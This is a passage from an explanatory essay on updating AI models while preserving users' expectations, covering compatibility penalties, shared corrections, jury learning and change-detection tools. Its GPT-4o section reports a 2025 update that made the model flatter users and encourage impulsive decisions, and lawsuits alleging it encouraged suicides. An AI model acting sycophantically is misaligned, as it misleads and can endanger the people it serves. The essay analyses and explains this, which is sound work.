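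Their remedy is an extra penalty in training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old model got right)

The ordinary loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. If the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. With λ set to 1, the loss stays at 0.51 if the old model got the case wrong but doubles to 1.02 if the old model got it right. A larger λ puts more weight on preserving the old model's successes when training the new one.

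In the experiments, developers could gain a fair amount of compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell faster as they required more compatibility. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was unreliable.

The score treats all the old model's successes alike, although a user may never have trusted some of them. If a loan officer always checks self-employed applicants, new errors on those applicants will not mislead her. Bansal and colleagues therefore distinguish an update that fits one person's expectations from one that suits everybody because it preserves every correct answer. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user. In one test, choosing the best of several versions for each of six users improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy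 by 4% to 61%. But some versions made it worse for particular users, by up to 22%, so a developer would have to test the method on each user.

Retraining people is another option, though busy experts will not take a course after every update. A summary of changes would be quicker, but Bansal and colleagues warn that the differences between two models are often impossible to explain in terms people can understand.

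### Whose corrections a shared model should follow

EluciDebug's users worked on their own classifiers, so their corrections affected nobody else. If two loan officers edited one shared model, one might raise the weight of self-employment and the other lower it. Averaging their changes would give a weight that neither wanted, and keeping the latest change would favour whoever edits most often. Giving each officer a personal model would avoid the conflict, but then an applicant's chances would depend on which officer handled the application.

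Different kinds of correction need different rules. An applicant with a payslip should be able to correct a salary in the file, and in the EU the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. An officer can set preferences that affect only the display. A change to how the model weighs applicants affects people who have no part in the discussion, so officers should propose it, and a named manager should approve it only after testing it on past applications. The bank also has to consider the motives behind a proposed correction, because fraudsters would want to change the model in their favour.

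Tests on past cases can't settle disagreements about values. Wikipedia's editors could keep their disagreements on record and choose their own thresholds. *Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, describes a way to train a classifier so that people choose explicitly whose judgments it follows. The model predicts how many different individuals would each label a comment, for example as toxic or acceptable. Whoever runs the system then decides which groups should make up a "jury", and the classifier follows the jury's predicted verdict. When practitioners chose more diverse juries, 14% of the classifications changed. Someone still has to decide who should sit on the jury, but others can see that decision and question it.

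### How OpenAI changed and withdrew GPT-4o

Hundreds of millions of people used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in 2025, and many of them used a model called GPT-4o. On 25 April that year, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began reversing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A very large number of users were in effect correcting the model, and every rating may have been sincere. People liked individual answers that agreed with them, but their combined ratings produced a model that agreed too much. The new version passed automated tests and pleased the users who tried it first. Some expert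 testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. The company later promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

A more lasting dispute began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested. Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign in *"Please, Don't Kill the Only Model That Still Feels Human"*. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others saw it as a companion. Private complaints also grew into a collective protest because OpenAI had taken away the choice without asking users. Posts from a campaign can't show how common these feelings were among all users, but they do show effects that benchmarks don't measure. GPT-5 scored higher on most tests, yet a writer who had spent months learning how to get a certain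 tone from GPT-4o had to start again.

Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. The company then made its newer models warmer and gave users more control over their style. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Two weeks was short notice for people who depended on the model, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still a very large number.

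Keeping the old model might also have been wrong. By then, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives who took their own lives. A developer should remove a behaviour that harms people, even if some users rely on it. Those users still need a warning, time to adjust and a way to save their work.

### Finding out what has changed

When answers are clearly right or wrong, developers can count negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple trained a small add-on for a new language model to reduce these flips. The add-on cut them by up to 40% in an update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2.

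Some changes to a model break people's work without making its answers worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A person could easily delete the marks, but software that fed the code straight into another program would stop working.

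The first edition of the same study made a misleading comparison. It reported that GPT-4 had almost lost the ability to recognise prime numbers, but every number in the test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added numbers that were not prime and found that the older version nearly always answered "prime", while the newer one nearly always answered "not prime". The model's usual answer had changed, but there was little evidence that either version could tell primes from other numbers.

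Tone is harder to count. *VibeCheck* (2024), by Lisa Dunlap and colleagues, has one language model read pairs of answers and suggest how they differ, for example in friendliness or humour. Other models then score many more answers for each trait. In a comparison of Llama 3 with two rival models, the trait scores predicted which model had written an answer with 80% accuracy, but which answer people preferred with only 61% accuracy. A developer could use this method to detect that a new version is colder, but would need another way to decide whether that matters.

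Anthropic's Petri, a free tool released in 2025, tests for problems that appear only over a longer conversation. One model plays the user in many invented situations, and another scores the replies for traits such as flattery. Running the same situations on a model before and after an update gives a direct comparison, although the scores depend on the scoring model's judgement.

Researchers can also compare the networks' internal features. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken look for features that one model has and another lacks. This can reveal a difference that nobody thought to test for, but someone still has to work out what the feature does and whether users will notice it.

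All these methods compare one model with another but don't measure what users believe. A bank that plans to replace its loan model can run both versions on last year's applications and pick out the negative flips. It should then show loan officers some of those applications and ask what they expect the model to do. If officers confidently expect the old answer, the bank should warn them about that type of case before the new model goes live and keep the old version ready in case the warning doesn't work.
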